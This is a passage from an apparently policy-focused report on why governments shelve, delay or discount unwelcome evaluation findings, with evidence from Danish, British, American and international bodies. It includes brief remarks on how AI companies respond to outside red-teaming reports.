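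A third experiment tested whether more evidence would help. Councilors compared two providers of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five rows of figures. Every row favored the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the increase came from the supporters, whose accuracy rose from 77 to 92 percent. The opponents' accuracy didn't improve. When the public provider was better, the gap also seemed to grow, but that could have been chance.

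This only weakly supports the popular idea that evidence backfires. In every row the worse provider had more successful patients in total, because it had treated more people. A councilor who compared raw totals would have seen the wrong answer apparently confirmed five times instead of once. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, wrote that they still expected evidence to change political attitudes eventually, in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*.

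Aid officials, unlike politicians, are supposed to be impartial. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Staff saw the same table of numbers, presented either as results from a skin cream trial or as results from a study of whether minimum wages help the poor. Sixty-five percent read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only 45 percent did when it was about minimum wages, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

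Ideology explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Staff who wanted more equal incomes were more likely to misread figures showing that minimum wages hurt the poor, and staff who favored larger income differences were more likely to misread figures showing the opposite. But people with extreme views were only 6 or 7 points less accurate than people with neutral ones. The minimum wage question may have been harder because it was about districts that had or hadn't changed a law, rather than patients who had or hadn't used a cream. The Danish experiment is better evidence of bias because it changed only the labels.

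Banuri and his co-authors tested the effect of discussion, but not of adding evidence. At a staff retreat, 81 British aid economists answered the minimum wage question alone in the morning, and most answered it again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12 percent. The economists were seeing the question for the second time, so practice might account for the improvement.

In the same survey, staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 22 percent chose the gamble, compared with 65 percent when it described them as deaths. Discussing the choice in pairs made no difference to this effect. A press office that controls only the wording of a result can apparently influence even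 trained staff.

### Good news and bad news

An official can read a table correctly without changing their mind. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how much people revised their beliefs after seeing new evidence. Their 400 respondents were government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Respondents estimated how much a program would raise school enrollment, saw hypothetical results from two new studies, then estimated again. The experiment randomly assigned each respondent results that were either better or worse than they had expected.

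The researchers calculated the weight, k, that each person gave to the new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

The weight a person gives new evidence, k, is 0 if they ignore the evidence and 1 if they adopt it completely. In one version of the analysis, k was 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 points and gives good news a weight of 0.5 and bad news a weight of 0.33. Evidence of a 5-point gain would raise the official's estimate to 4, while evidence of a 1-point gain would lower it only to about 2.3.

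That version included everyone with a k between −0.5 and 1.5, to allow for slips with the survey's sliders. When Vivalt and Coville kept only people with a k between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant. Only 55 percent of the answers were in that range, so nearly half the time people moved away from the evidence or overshot it. With data this noisy, a preference for good news is plausible but not well established. In a more general experiment, reported in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, Coutts (2017) found that people gave more weight to bad news.

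Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of them, although they knew less about the existing studies. The two groups differed more in these starting beliefs than in bias, which wasn't clearly greater among officials. A minister who is already certain that coaching raises employment by five percentage points can dismiss a null result without being especially averse to bad news.

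Vivalt and Coville also had respondents divide a small sum of real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one person's choice. The evidence respondents had seen affected what they funded. Those who had seen estimates for cash transfers that were one point higher gave cash transfers 7 percentage points more of the money, and those who had seen less precise estimates gave them 8 percentage points less.

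### What mayors and cities did

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, could trade prize-draw tickets for the findings of a study on early childhood programs, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their estimates toward the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. The researchers found little sign that officials favored good news or results that matched their beliefs, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out either.

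J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, summarizes the other experiment in *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions*. The researchers randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor lectured for half an hour on studies showing that such letters work and then took questions. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. When the researchers phoned local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of the towns in the comparison group were using reminder letters. A mayor's attendance at the session raised the chance that the town used them by 10 percentage points.

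Most invited mayors stayed away, so the invitation raised use of the letters by only about 4 points. The session may also have worked by reminding mayors of their problem with unpaid taxes, and it gave them a template for the letter. Still, a single lecture changed what some towns were doing more than a year later. This was an easy case, because the letters are cheap and bring in money, and the evidence didn't threaten anyone's program.

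The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team helps city departments test "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation meant to get people to do things like pay a bill on time. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos spent a year finding out what happened after the 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities ran with the team between 2015 and 2019. The cities went on to use the tested change in only 27 percent of cases, even though city staff had helped design the messages and had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand.

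The strength of the evidence hardly seemed to matter. Cities adopted 30 percent of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 percent of the rest. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. It mattered much more whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities kept the new version 67 percent of the time when they had, and 12 percent of the time when the message was new. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of nudge units, to predict this 55-point gap, and their average guess was 11 points.

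The paper's percentages can be turned back into numbers of trials:

| | Adopted after a significant improvement | Adopted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an existing message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| New message | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Cities seem to have paid attention to the results for existing messages, although 21 trials are too few to be sure. They left 22 of the 23 successful new messages unused, including two with effects of more than 20 percentage points.

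DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organizational inertia, an organization's tendency to continue its existing routines. If a department mails a tax notice every year, somebody already has the job of sending it, and improving the wording takes little effort. With a new reminder, nobody has that job once the trial ends. Cities that didn't adopt a new message had stopped sending anything, rather than choosing different wording.

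Other explanations fit less well. Printing costs can't be the main reason, because the gap was just as large for emails and texts. The gap also appeared between departments of the same city, so it isn't simply that well-run cities send more mail. City staff hadn't all forgotten the results either, since they recalled them correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they brought them up. But nobody randomly assigned which trials would use existing messages, so some unmeasured difference between the trials could still explain part of the gap.

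The researchers then asked officials what would help a city adopt a successful nudge. The officials rated priority from senior decision makers as most helpful, and stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. One described evaluation as "an 'extra' on top of employees doing their regular jobs".

### Why the experiments disagree

The Danish councilors misread simple figures, while the Brazilian mayors listened to research and acted on it. But the topics were very different. The left and right disagree about private schools and minimum wages, whereas few mayors object on ideological grounds to collecting taxes that people already owe.

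The tasks differed too. Hjort's team told officials what a study had found, whereas the Danish councilors had to work it out from a table in which the obvious answer was wrong. Motivated reasoning probably has a larger effect when readers must interpret the data themselves. If so, an evaluator should state the main comparison in words and not leave officials to find it in an appendix. But none of these studies presented the same finding both ways to the same kind of official.

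The results from Brazil and the American cities are more similar than they first appear. Even after a 10-point increase, most of the mayors who came to the session still had no reminder letters in place. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data, towns that were already sending a letter seemed much more likely to adopt the recommended wording, which is consistent with inertia. This evidence is only suggestive, because another model fitted the data about as well.

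### Shelving without a motive

The American cities did not act on results they had good reason to like, and nobody had to hide the 22 successful new messages or argue against them for this to happen. So a government's failure to act on a published finding is, by itself, poor evidence that officials disliked it.

To understand why a department ignored an unfavorable finding, it would help to know how it handles favorable findings that take as much work to act on. If it quickly expands programs after favorable studies but ignores unfavorable ones, it probably has a motive. If it ignores both, routine inaction is the more likely cause. Both causes can also be present, because a minister who dislikes a result doesn't need to attack it if nothing will happen anyway.

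The city trials were about starting something, but unwelcome evaluations usually give officials a reason to stop something, so inertia favors the program. If the department renews the coaching program's budget every year unless someone objects, a null result changes nothing until someone takes the trouble to object. If the funding instead expired unless the minister signed a renewal after reading the evaluation, inertia would end the program. None of these experiments tested this directly, but it fits the history of the job training program for young people, whose bad results reached Congress when it was looking for savings, and of the school districts that kept D.A.R.E. even though nearly all their officials had heard the findings.

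Publishing a report sooner or making it more rigorous wouldn't have done much to get the unused messages adopted. That required someone with the authority and time to use them. The easiest way to make sure there is such a person is to choose, before the study starts, which decision it will inform and who will make that decision, and to schedule the results to arrive beforehand.

Something similar may happen inside AI companies. Unlike a test that staff must review before a model's release, an outside report about a model already on sale has no assigned reader or deadline unless a manager assigns the work. Casper's team found no documented company response to 154 serious findings. Some of these may have been overlooked because no one was assigned to review them, not because anyone objected to them.

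That is a guess based on letters about taxes and parking fines. None of these experiments used AI evaluation results or followed managers at AI companies. DellaVigna and colleagues knew of no comprehensive record of whether companies adopt the results of their own experiments, and thought the profit motive made firms less likely to share such a record. The Danish design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show managers the same red-teaming results, labeled at random as coming from their own model or a competitor's, and ask whether the model was safe to release. Finding out whether managers acted on such results would be harder, because the company would have to let someone check a year later.

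## Publication deadlines, registers and contract clauses

The American cities left most of the successful new messages unused even though they had the trial results. Rules can't do much about that, but they can make it harder for a sponsor to keep results from everyone else. A government can set a publication deadline, list its studies in a public register, or sign contracts that let evaluators publish without permission. Britain has both a deadline and a register, but a department that dislikes a result can still get around either.

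### The British 12-week rule

Under *Publishing research and analysis in government* (2015), a protocol from the civil service's network of social researchers, Government Social Research, departments should normally publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final output. The rule covers evaluations, surveys and literature reviews, whether civil servants or outside contractors do the work. Nobody should have, or appear to have, an opportunity to alter, withhold or delay the findings for political reasons.

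The publication deadline runs from the "agreed final draft", meaning one the department has received and accepted. Peer review and any translation come first, and both are good reasons to wait. Reviewers get up to a month, and the authors get up to another for revisions. But the sponsor decides when to accept a draft, and the protocol doesn't limit the rounds of revision. A department that receives a draft in March and accepts it on December 1 has until late February to publish. The Troubled Families impact study came out about seven weeks after the researchers finished it, well within the limit, despite the long delay beforehand.

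Once the 12 weeks have started, the department can time the release to match a policy announcement or hold the report for a "bundle" of others. It can also withhold research that is of poor quality or whose publication would threaten national security, destabilize the economy or otherwise be against the public interest. The quality exception is sensible, but the department applies it to its own studies, and almost any evaluation has some flaw it could cite.

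Nobody has to approve an extension. If a department misses the deadline, staff should notify its senior analyst and record the reason, which might be an election period or a legal problem. A group of departmental directors of analysis monitors how often departments miss deadlines and refers systematic problems to a group of senior analysts. The protocol includes no penalty, and explaining a decision not to publish is good practice but not required.

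The government revised the protocol in 2022. According to the Government Office for Science's *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence* (2022), the main addition was that departments must publish research protocols and analysis plans before a study. Departments still control when the deadline period starts, because the 12 weeks for an evaluation report run from sign-off by the department's own internal processes, according to the government's *Evaluation Registry FAQs*.

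### A minister refuses to publish

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) broke the 12-week rule openly. It had hired the research agency NatCen to interview 120 disabled people about their benefits and how they used them. Benefits and Work's *Government breaks own rules to cover up how disabled claimants are treated* reports that the bid pack asked for a final report "for publication". The charity Disability Rights UK reported that after seeing the first draft, DWP told NatCen to reduce references to "unmet needs" and delete some of the analysis.

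NatCen submitted the final report on September 16, 2020. If DWP had accepted it that day, the publication deadline would have been December 9. A year later the report was still unpublished, and ministers didn't claim it was unfinished. In a written parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament, the government described the protocol as guidance and said ministers should consider publication case by case. The government relied on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for material about forming government policy.

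Ministers need some privacy while they work out a policy, or officials will stop giving them frank advice. The information regulator, the ICO, accepted this exemption for NatCen's first draft. But interviews with claimants aren't advice to ministers, and DWP had commissioned this report for the public. The exemption also hinders outside scrutiny, because the case for privacy is strongest while a policy is undecided, which is when a finding could do the most to change it.

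Thérèse Coffey, the secretary of state, repeatedly refused the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee's requests for the report. In January 2022 the committee's chair, Stephen Timms, told NatCen that the committee was using its powers to order a copy and that it would have preferred DWP to publish the report. Civil Service World's *MPs to forcibly publish report on benefits system* quotes him calling this a "highly unusual step". The report was public by early February, about 14 months after the December 2020 deadline. According to Ekklesia's *Disability benefit report DWP refused to make public is published* (2022), it described people with no income besides benefits who often couldn't afford essentials such as food, rent and heating.

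The protocol helped the committee, because Timms could cite a written rule that DWP had broken. But the committee had to use a power it rarely uses to get the report out, and most evaluations don't attract that much interest.

Late reports are also easy to undercount. In answer to an information request, the Scottish Government (2026) listed just three delayed social research reports among those it had commissioned since 2019. One, about policies affecting Gypsy and Traveller communities, was due in March 2024 and came out in June 2025. The list covered only contracted work with a publicly announced publication date, so a report with no announced date could not be counted as late.

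### What the Evaluation Registry covers

In 2016, Sedley recommended a single public register of government research. Britain opened one for evaluations in March 2025, having made its use compulsory for central departments in April 2024. The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, runs the register. The Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* requires departments to enter each evaluation once they have approved the plan, and no later than the first round of data collection.

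In their 2026 guidance for the Task Force, *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink call registration a "commitment device". As the disclosure model suggests, a department that has publicly announced a study will have to explain why if no report appears.

The Evaluation Task Force (2025) counted 1,281 completed evaluations and 353 planned or ongoing ones in March 2025. The Evaluation Task Force (2026) reported that the total had passed 2,000 by June 2026. That is a big improvement on the records Sedley found, but nobody has published an estimate of how many evaluations are missing. When a member of the House of Lords asked for one, the minister gave no figure and said only that departments had notified the Task Force of one exempt evaluation since April 2024 (Twycross, 2025, in *Government Departments*).

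A single exemption in nine months could mean that departments register nearly everything, or that they leave evaluations out without telling anyone. Another minister, Gould (2024), confirmed in *Procurement* that departments decide for themselves what to withhold. An outsider could check by searching the register for each evaluation contract that departments have announced. This would miss studies by a department's own staff but would give a rough idea of the gaps.

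The register's exemptions are broad. A department can leave out an evaluation that the Freedom of Information Act would let it withhold, on grounds such as commercial interests, the conduct of public affairs or policy formulation, which is the ground DWP used. It also has to leave out policies under embargo and anything marked "official-sensitive" or higher. Agencies and other arm's-length bodies don't have to register their evaluations. Even without an exemption, NatCen's interviews might never have appeared on the register, because it excludes social research that isn't part of an evaluation.

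Departments have to give a planned publication date, which the Task Force uses to spot withheld results. But they can change the date whenever they like, so a late report can appear to be on time. Timelines do slip for honest reasons, so changes shouldn't be banned. Keeping the original date next to the new one would be enough to show the delay.

If a department keeps failing to register its evaluations, the Task Force can report it to the statistics regulator and to the Treasury teams that oversee its spending. This is a more serious threat than anything in the 2015 protocol, because the Treasury controls the department's funding.

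The register doesn't require anyone to commission a study. Evaluation is compulsory only for major projects and when the Treasury asks for it. Even among major projects, only 34 percent had good evaluation plans in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2019. But a missing entry can prompt someone to ask why a large program isn't being studied.

### Changing the main outcome

A register entry needs the evaluation's title, type and methods, but not the main outcome it will measure. The department also doesn't have to upload the evaluation plan. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 rule on publishing analysis plans in advance. The 2026 guidance asks departments to publish those plans only "where proportionate".

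The coaching department could therefore register an impact evaluation, measure 20 outcomes and lead its report with whichever one improved. Suppose coaching does nothing and the outcomes are unrelated. Each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but the department would still have a fair chance of finding a benefit to report. If it had named employment after a year as the main outcome in advance, readers could see that it had switched to a different one.

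Researchers are asked to state a main outcome when they register a medical trial. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They compared trials published before 2000 with later trials, which were all listed on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

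| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers used to measure several outcomes and report the most successful one as the main result, which is harder to do after declaring a main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome showed a significant benefit. If researchers had been free to present those as the main result, 48 to 56 percent of the later trials would have been positive, close to the earlier 57 percent. The exact figure depends on whether the 12 included the two trials that succeeded on their declared outcome.

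But none of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Routine heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, but they say they can't show that registration caused the drop. For example, researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so the later drugs weren't being tested against stronger alternatives.

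By the start dates in the paper, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those researchers registered before publishing but after starting, so registration can't have fixed their main outcome from the beginning. Registration probably explains some of the fall in reported successes, though a comparison of registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be much better evidence. The 12 trials that succeeded on an outcome other than their main one are more convincing than the before-and-after figures, because they show directly how often researchers had a better result they could have reported instead.

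The heart trials also provide little evidence about hidden studies. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so the fall from 57 to 8 percent concerns which result researchers present as the main one. The British register was built mainly to stop departments from withholding whole reports, and without a declared main outcome it can't offer the protection that the heart trials may have had.

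### Who can publish under the contract

Deadlines and registers both leave the sponsor to release the report, but a contract can let the evaluators release it themselves. Some contracts give the sponsor a fixed period to comment, after which the evaluators can publish whatever they think is right. Others let the sponsor postpone publication for a set time, perhaps to file a patent or remove confidential data. The strictest forbid publication without the sponsor's approval. AI companies and their outside evaluators argue over the same powers.

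The US government has long had standard clauses at both ends of this range. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's general clause on data rights lets a contractor publish data it first produces under the contract, unless the contract or the law forbids it. The "special works" clause requires the contractor to get the contracting officer's written permission. Agencies use it when they want data mainly for their own purposes or need to limit who sees the data. So two evaluators doing the same study for the same agency could have opposite publication rights, depending on which clause an official chose before the study began.

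The 2015 British protocol is vaguer. It says that a department that lets the contractor own the rights to the research should encourage prompt publication. Otherwise, the department keeps control over the format and content of what is published. When DWP asked for a report "for publication", it was describing its intention at the time. To protect the finding, the contract would also have had to let NatCen publish if DWP didn't.

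Restrictions on publishing were common in medicine in the 1990s. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues, in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), read the protocols of 44 drug industry trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of them limited the researchers' right to publish. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits. The figures can't be applied to governments, because they come from one city 30 years ago and from companies testing products they wanted to sell.

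Sponsors can get around even a good publication clause. They can start the comment period only when they consider the draft complete, or use a separate confidentiality clause to keep the data from anyone who wants to check the report. Evaluators who want the next contract may also decide not to use their right to publish.

### One null result under two clauses

Suppose that on September 1 the coaching evaluators send the department a draft reporting their null result. The finance ministry will decide the coaching budget on November 20. One version of the contract gives the department 60 days to comment, and the other requires its approval.

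In either case the department replies on October 20. The evaluators agree to mention that a small benefit is still possible, but they refuse to change "no detectable effect" to "early signs of promise".

| Date | 60 days to comment | Approval required |
|---|---|---|
| October 31 | The comment period ends | The department is still considering the draft |
| November 3 | The evaluators publish | The evaluators send a revised draft |
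| November 20 | The ministry has the report when it settles the budget | The ministry settles the budget without the report |
| January 15 | | The department accepts a final text |
| April 9 | | The 12-week publication limit runs out |

Under the approval clause, the department can delay publication until after the budget decision by continuing to ask questions, without ever refusing to publish. The evaluators can give way on the wording or wait, but by January they have less reason to hold out because the decision has already gone the department's way. The department could publish in April, more than seven months after it got the draft, without breaking the 12-week rule.

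If the department has only a right to comment, it loses its influence when the 60 days end, though it can still publish a reply. The contract can let it remove details that raise a real concern about personal data or security, without giving it a say over the conclusions.

However, a comment clause lets stubborn evaluators publish a mistake even when the sponsor has correctly objected to it. A department that can't control the report may also be less willing to pay for a study at all, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

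### What the rules leave open

| How a finding is lost | Publication deadline | Register | Comment-only clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | No protection | Makes the gap easier to notice | No protection, and may discourage studies |
| Withheld | Protects only if someone can enforce it | Lets outsiders see that a report is missing | Evaluators can publish it themselves |
| Delayed | Limits delay after the final draft | Shows delay if the original date is kept | Limits delay after the first full draft |
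| Reframed | No protection | Protects if the main outcome is declared in advance | Protects the report but not the press notice |
| Discounted | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Shelved | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Even if the evaluators publish on November 3, the minister's advisers can still tell the finance ministry that the trial was too small to prove anything. No publication rule can stop them or make the ministry reject the claim. Blumenau and colleagues recommend that every statistical analysis plan include a power calculation, which estimates the smallest effect a study can reliably detect. For a trial of 10,000 people, that effect would be a little under three percentage points. If the department had published this figure before the trial, its advisers would struggle to argue that the trial was too small to test the minister's promise of a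 five-point effect.

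## Independent evaluation offices and auditors, and what happened when they were attacked

A department can get around a deadline or a register because it still commissions the study and decides when to accept the report. One alternative is to give the work to a permanent body that the department doesn't control. That body still depends on others to appoint its head, pay its staff and give it access to records, and these arrangements vary widely.

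| Body | Who chooses the head | Who sets the budget | Who it reports to | Access to records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group | The Bank's Board | The Board | The Board | Right to see Bank records | After the report goes to the Board |
| IMF's Independent Evaluation Office | The IMF's Board | The Board | The Board | Right to see most IMF records | Normal unless the Board objects |
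| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Congress | Legal right, and it can sue | GAO decides, though a member who requested a report can hold it for 30 days |
| UK National Audit Office | The House of Commons and the monarch | A committee of MPs | Parliament | Legal right | The auditor decides |
| Evaluation unit in a US department | The department's head | The department, from money Congress provides | The department's head | Whatever the department shares | Under the department's own policy |

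### Offices that answer to a board

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) judges how well the Bank's projects and policies work. According to the *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* (2016), IEG's head reports directly to the Bank's Board, which represents its member governments. The Bank's president therefore can't order IEG to change a conclusion.

In 2008 IEG criticized Doing Business, the Bank's ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Among other faults, IEG found that the ranking's staff relied on few informants and revised old figures without making the changes clear. The Bank dropped the ranking in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered the figures for China and other countries. IEG hadn't accused anyone of tampering, but it had asked for a public log of every change, which might have made tampering harder.

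IEG is closer to the Bank than its reporting line suggests. Much of its work is checking evaluations that project staff have written about their own projects, which lets it cover many more projects but means that staff are the first to write up the evidence. The Board it answers to also approved the loans. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank appoints Independent Evaluation Group Director and Inspection Panel member* (2019) notes that Alison Evans, whom the Bank's president announced as IEG's head in 2018, had earlier spent six years at the Bank as an economist. Such experience isn't a good reason to bar someone, because it helps an evaluator know where to look. The Board does commission outside reviews of IEG, most recently in 2022, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *External Reviews*.

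The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, has a similar office, the Independent Evaluation Office. Its director serves a single six-year term and can't join the IMF's regular staff afterward, so the director has no reappointment or future IMF staff job to protect.

In July 2016 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a review of the IMF's part in the rescues of Greece, Ireland and Portugal. Edwin Truman, in a brief for the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the review's language "bureaucratically constrained" but said it clearly criticized the IMF for allowing excessive political influence on its decisions, lacking a coherent strategy for the euro area, and breaking its own standard for transparency. Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, replied that the lending had been a "qualified success" that kept Greece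 in the euro. The office printed her response alongside its findings and released the volume nine days after the Board discussed it, going by the dates in *IEO Releases Report on the IMF and the Crises* (2016).

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office had more trouble getting the evidence than publishing it. The office complained that IMF staff hadn't supplied documents in a "timely manner", according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMF rebuked over role in troika* (2016). The office's report, *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal*, says that staff prepared many documents outside the usual channels and that the evaluators couldn't find written records on some sensitive matters. In some cases they couldn't establish who had made a decision or what that person had known.

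The gaps in the records may have an innocent explanation, since a leaked memo about a Greek default could have set off a bank run, and people working through a crisis don't always file their papers. But a right to see records doesn't help if nobody wrote them or nobody can find them. The office could tell the public about the gaps but couldn't fill them. An AI evaluator with full editorial control would have the same problem if a company's managers settled the important questions in conversation.

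### Auditors who answer to a legislature

GAO has about 3,000 employees and works for Congress, independently of the departments it audits. Its head, the comptroller general, serves one 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, through impeachment or a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty. GAO also has a legal right to departments' records, although in 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for the papers of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017.

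In September 2026 GAO found that President Trump had broken the law by canceling $810 million in spending without Congress's approval (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). Trump had used a "pocket rescission", in which the president proposes a cut so late in the budget year that the money expires before Congress has to respond. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, answered that GAO "has become hyper partisan" and that it judges legality by which party holds the White House. The administration also argues that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive.

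Vought's charge of bias has some basis. In 2021 GAO accepted President Biden's pause in spending on a border wall as a lawful delay, which many Republicans saw as a double standard. GAO reasoned that agencies still had to complete steps such as environmental reviews before they could spend the money. Anyone can read both decisions and judge whether the difference is real, so the charge can at least be checked. The argument about authority is harder to settle that way. It also shows GAO's main limit, which is that a department can carry on even after GAO publishes a finding that it acted illegally.

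Congress can ignore GAO too. Senator Rand Paul, whose committee oversees it, said that both parties agree GAO is objective, but that waste and fraud had grown because Congress didn't act on GAO's recommendations.

Britain's National Audit Office has similar protections. Its head serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only if both Houses of Parliament agree. The auditors used that freedom when they challenged the government's savings figure for Troubled Families. However, a 1983 law stops them from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives. They could ask whether the coaching department spent its money well, but not whether the government should have set out to help that group of people.

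Auditors also usually have to work with other people's evidence, as GAO did when it reviewed Westat's study of the anti-drug advertisements. An auditor can complain if a department never commissions an impact study, but seldom has the money or time to run a trial.

### Evaluators inside departments

The US Evidence Act of 2018 instead strengthened evaluation within departments. It requires large agencies to appoint an evaluation officer based on expertise, without regard to political affiliation, and to publish plans for the questions they intend to study. Vought's guidance of 2020 added five standards: relevance and utility, rigor, independence and objectivity, transparency, and ethics. An evaluator inside the department can get data and talk to managers more easily than an outsider can. But the law gives the officer no fixed term or separate budget, and neither the law nor the standards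 let the officer publish if the department's head refuses.

The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the Department of Education, had much stronger rights under its own 2002 law, and few evaluators inside any government were legally better placed to publish bad news. Its director has a six-year term and can publish without the education secretary's approval, though the secretary gets an advance copy. In April 2017 IES published a trial of a scheme that pays for some poor children in Washington, DC, to attend private schools. After a year, children offered a place had lower math scores than those who had lost the lottery. Betsy DeVos, a prominent supporter of such schemes, had become education secretary less than three months earlier.

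### Contracts and staff at the education institute

In February 2025 the department began ending IES's contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced 89 cancellations worth $881 million. That figure overstates the savings because it is the contracts' total value, which includes money already spent. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, dated December 1, 2026, counted 108 terminated contracts, some for studies the law required. The department hadn't consulted IES's acting director before ending the contracts.

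The cancellations stopped some trials partway through. One, Charting My Path for Future Success, had been testing extra support for high school students with disabilities, who lost that support when the trial stopped. IES later identified contracts that it needed to reinstate, renegotiate or replace, but a new contract can't always save an interrupted study. If a coaching trial stopped after six months and restarted a year later, researchers could still get employment records for the missing period, but they would have missed the chance to ask people how they were coping at the time.

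The department also decided that IES needed only 20 of its 192 staff to meet its legal duties. By January 2026, 170 had left, 106 of them through layoffs and most of the rest through retirement. The center that produces education statistics shrank from 104 people to 12. In September 2025, IES started to rebuild after finding that it lacked certain skills. It hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off. A year later, two people were filling five of its six leadership posts.

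Officials said the layoffs reflected a commitment to efficiency and accountability, would direct resources to students, parents and teachers, and were part of an effort to "reimagine" IES's work. A new administration is entitled to want different research, and some of the old contracts may have been poor value. But the department couldn't have known which ones, because it hadn't asked the person running the institute, and it had to reverse some of its decisions. GAO found that IES still had no strategic direction or workforce plan.

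This was probably not suppression. The department ended contracts in bulk, mostly before anyone knew the results, so it would be hard to argue that it had targeted studies likely to embarrass it. The public still lost the findings, and IES's right to publish without permission did not help with studies that were never finished.

Congress had also provided money for new research, but the White House budget office held some of it back for months. The office was under Vought, whose 2020 guidance had told agencies to publish unfavorable findings. In September 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (Lieberman, 2026) reported that the administration had lost a case about withheld education research money. Law360's *Ed. Dept. Says It Will Fund Research But Opposes Court Order* reported that the government had told a federal judge in Massachusetts it intended to spend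 the funds before they expired but didn't want an order requiring it to. IES finished spending more than $170 million by the September 30 deadline, according to *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (Lieberman, 2026).

The courts did less to protect the staff. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the department go ahead with layoffs while lawsuits continued, so IES had very few people to oversee the research by the time it got its money.

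### The dismissals of 2025

Inspectors general audit programs and investigate waste and fraud inside their own departments. On January 24, 2025, Trump fired 17 of them, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

Congress had tried to prevent this. After Trump fired inspectors general in his first term, saying only that he had lost confidence in them, a 2022 amendment required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Law & Crime). Trump gave neither before the 2025 firings. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate eight of the inspectors general, because losing 30 days of work wasn't "irreparable harm", the legal test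 for such an order (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She also noted that Trump could fire them again if he followed the procedure (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* listed the case as ongoing in August 2026, 19 months after the firings.

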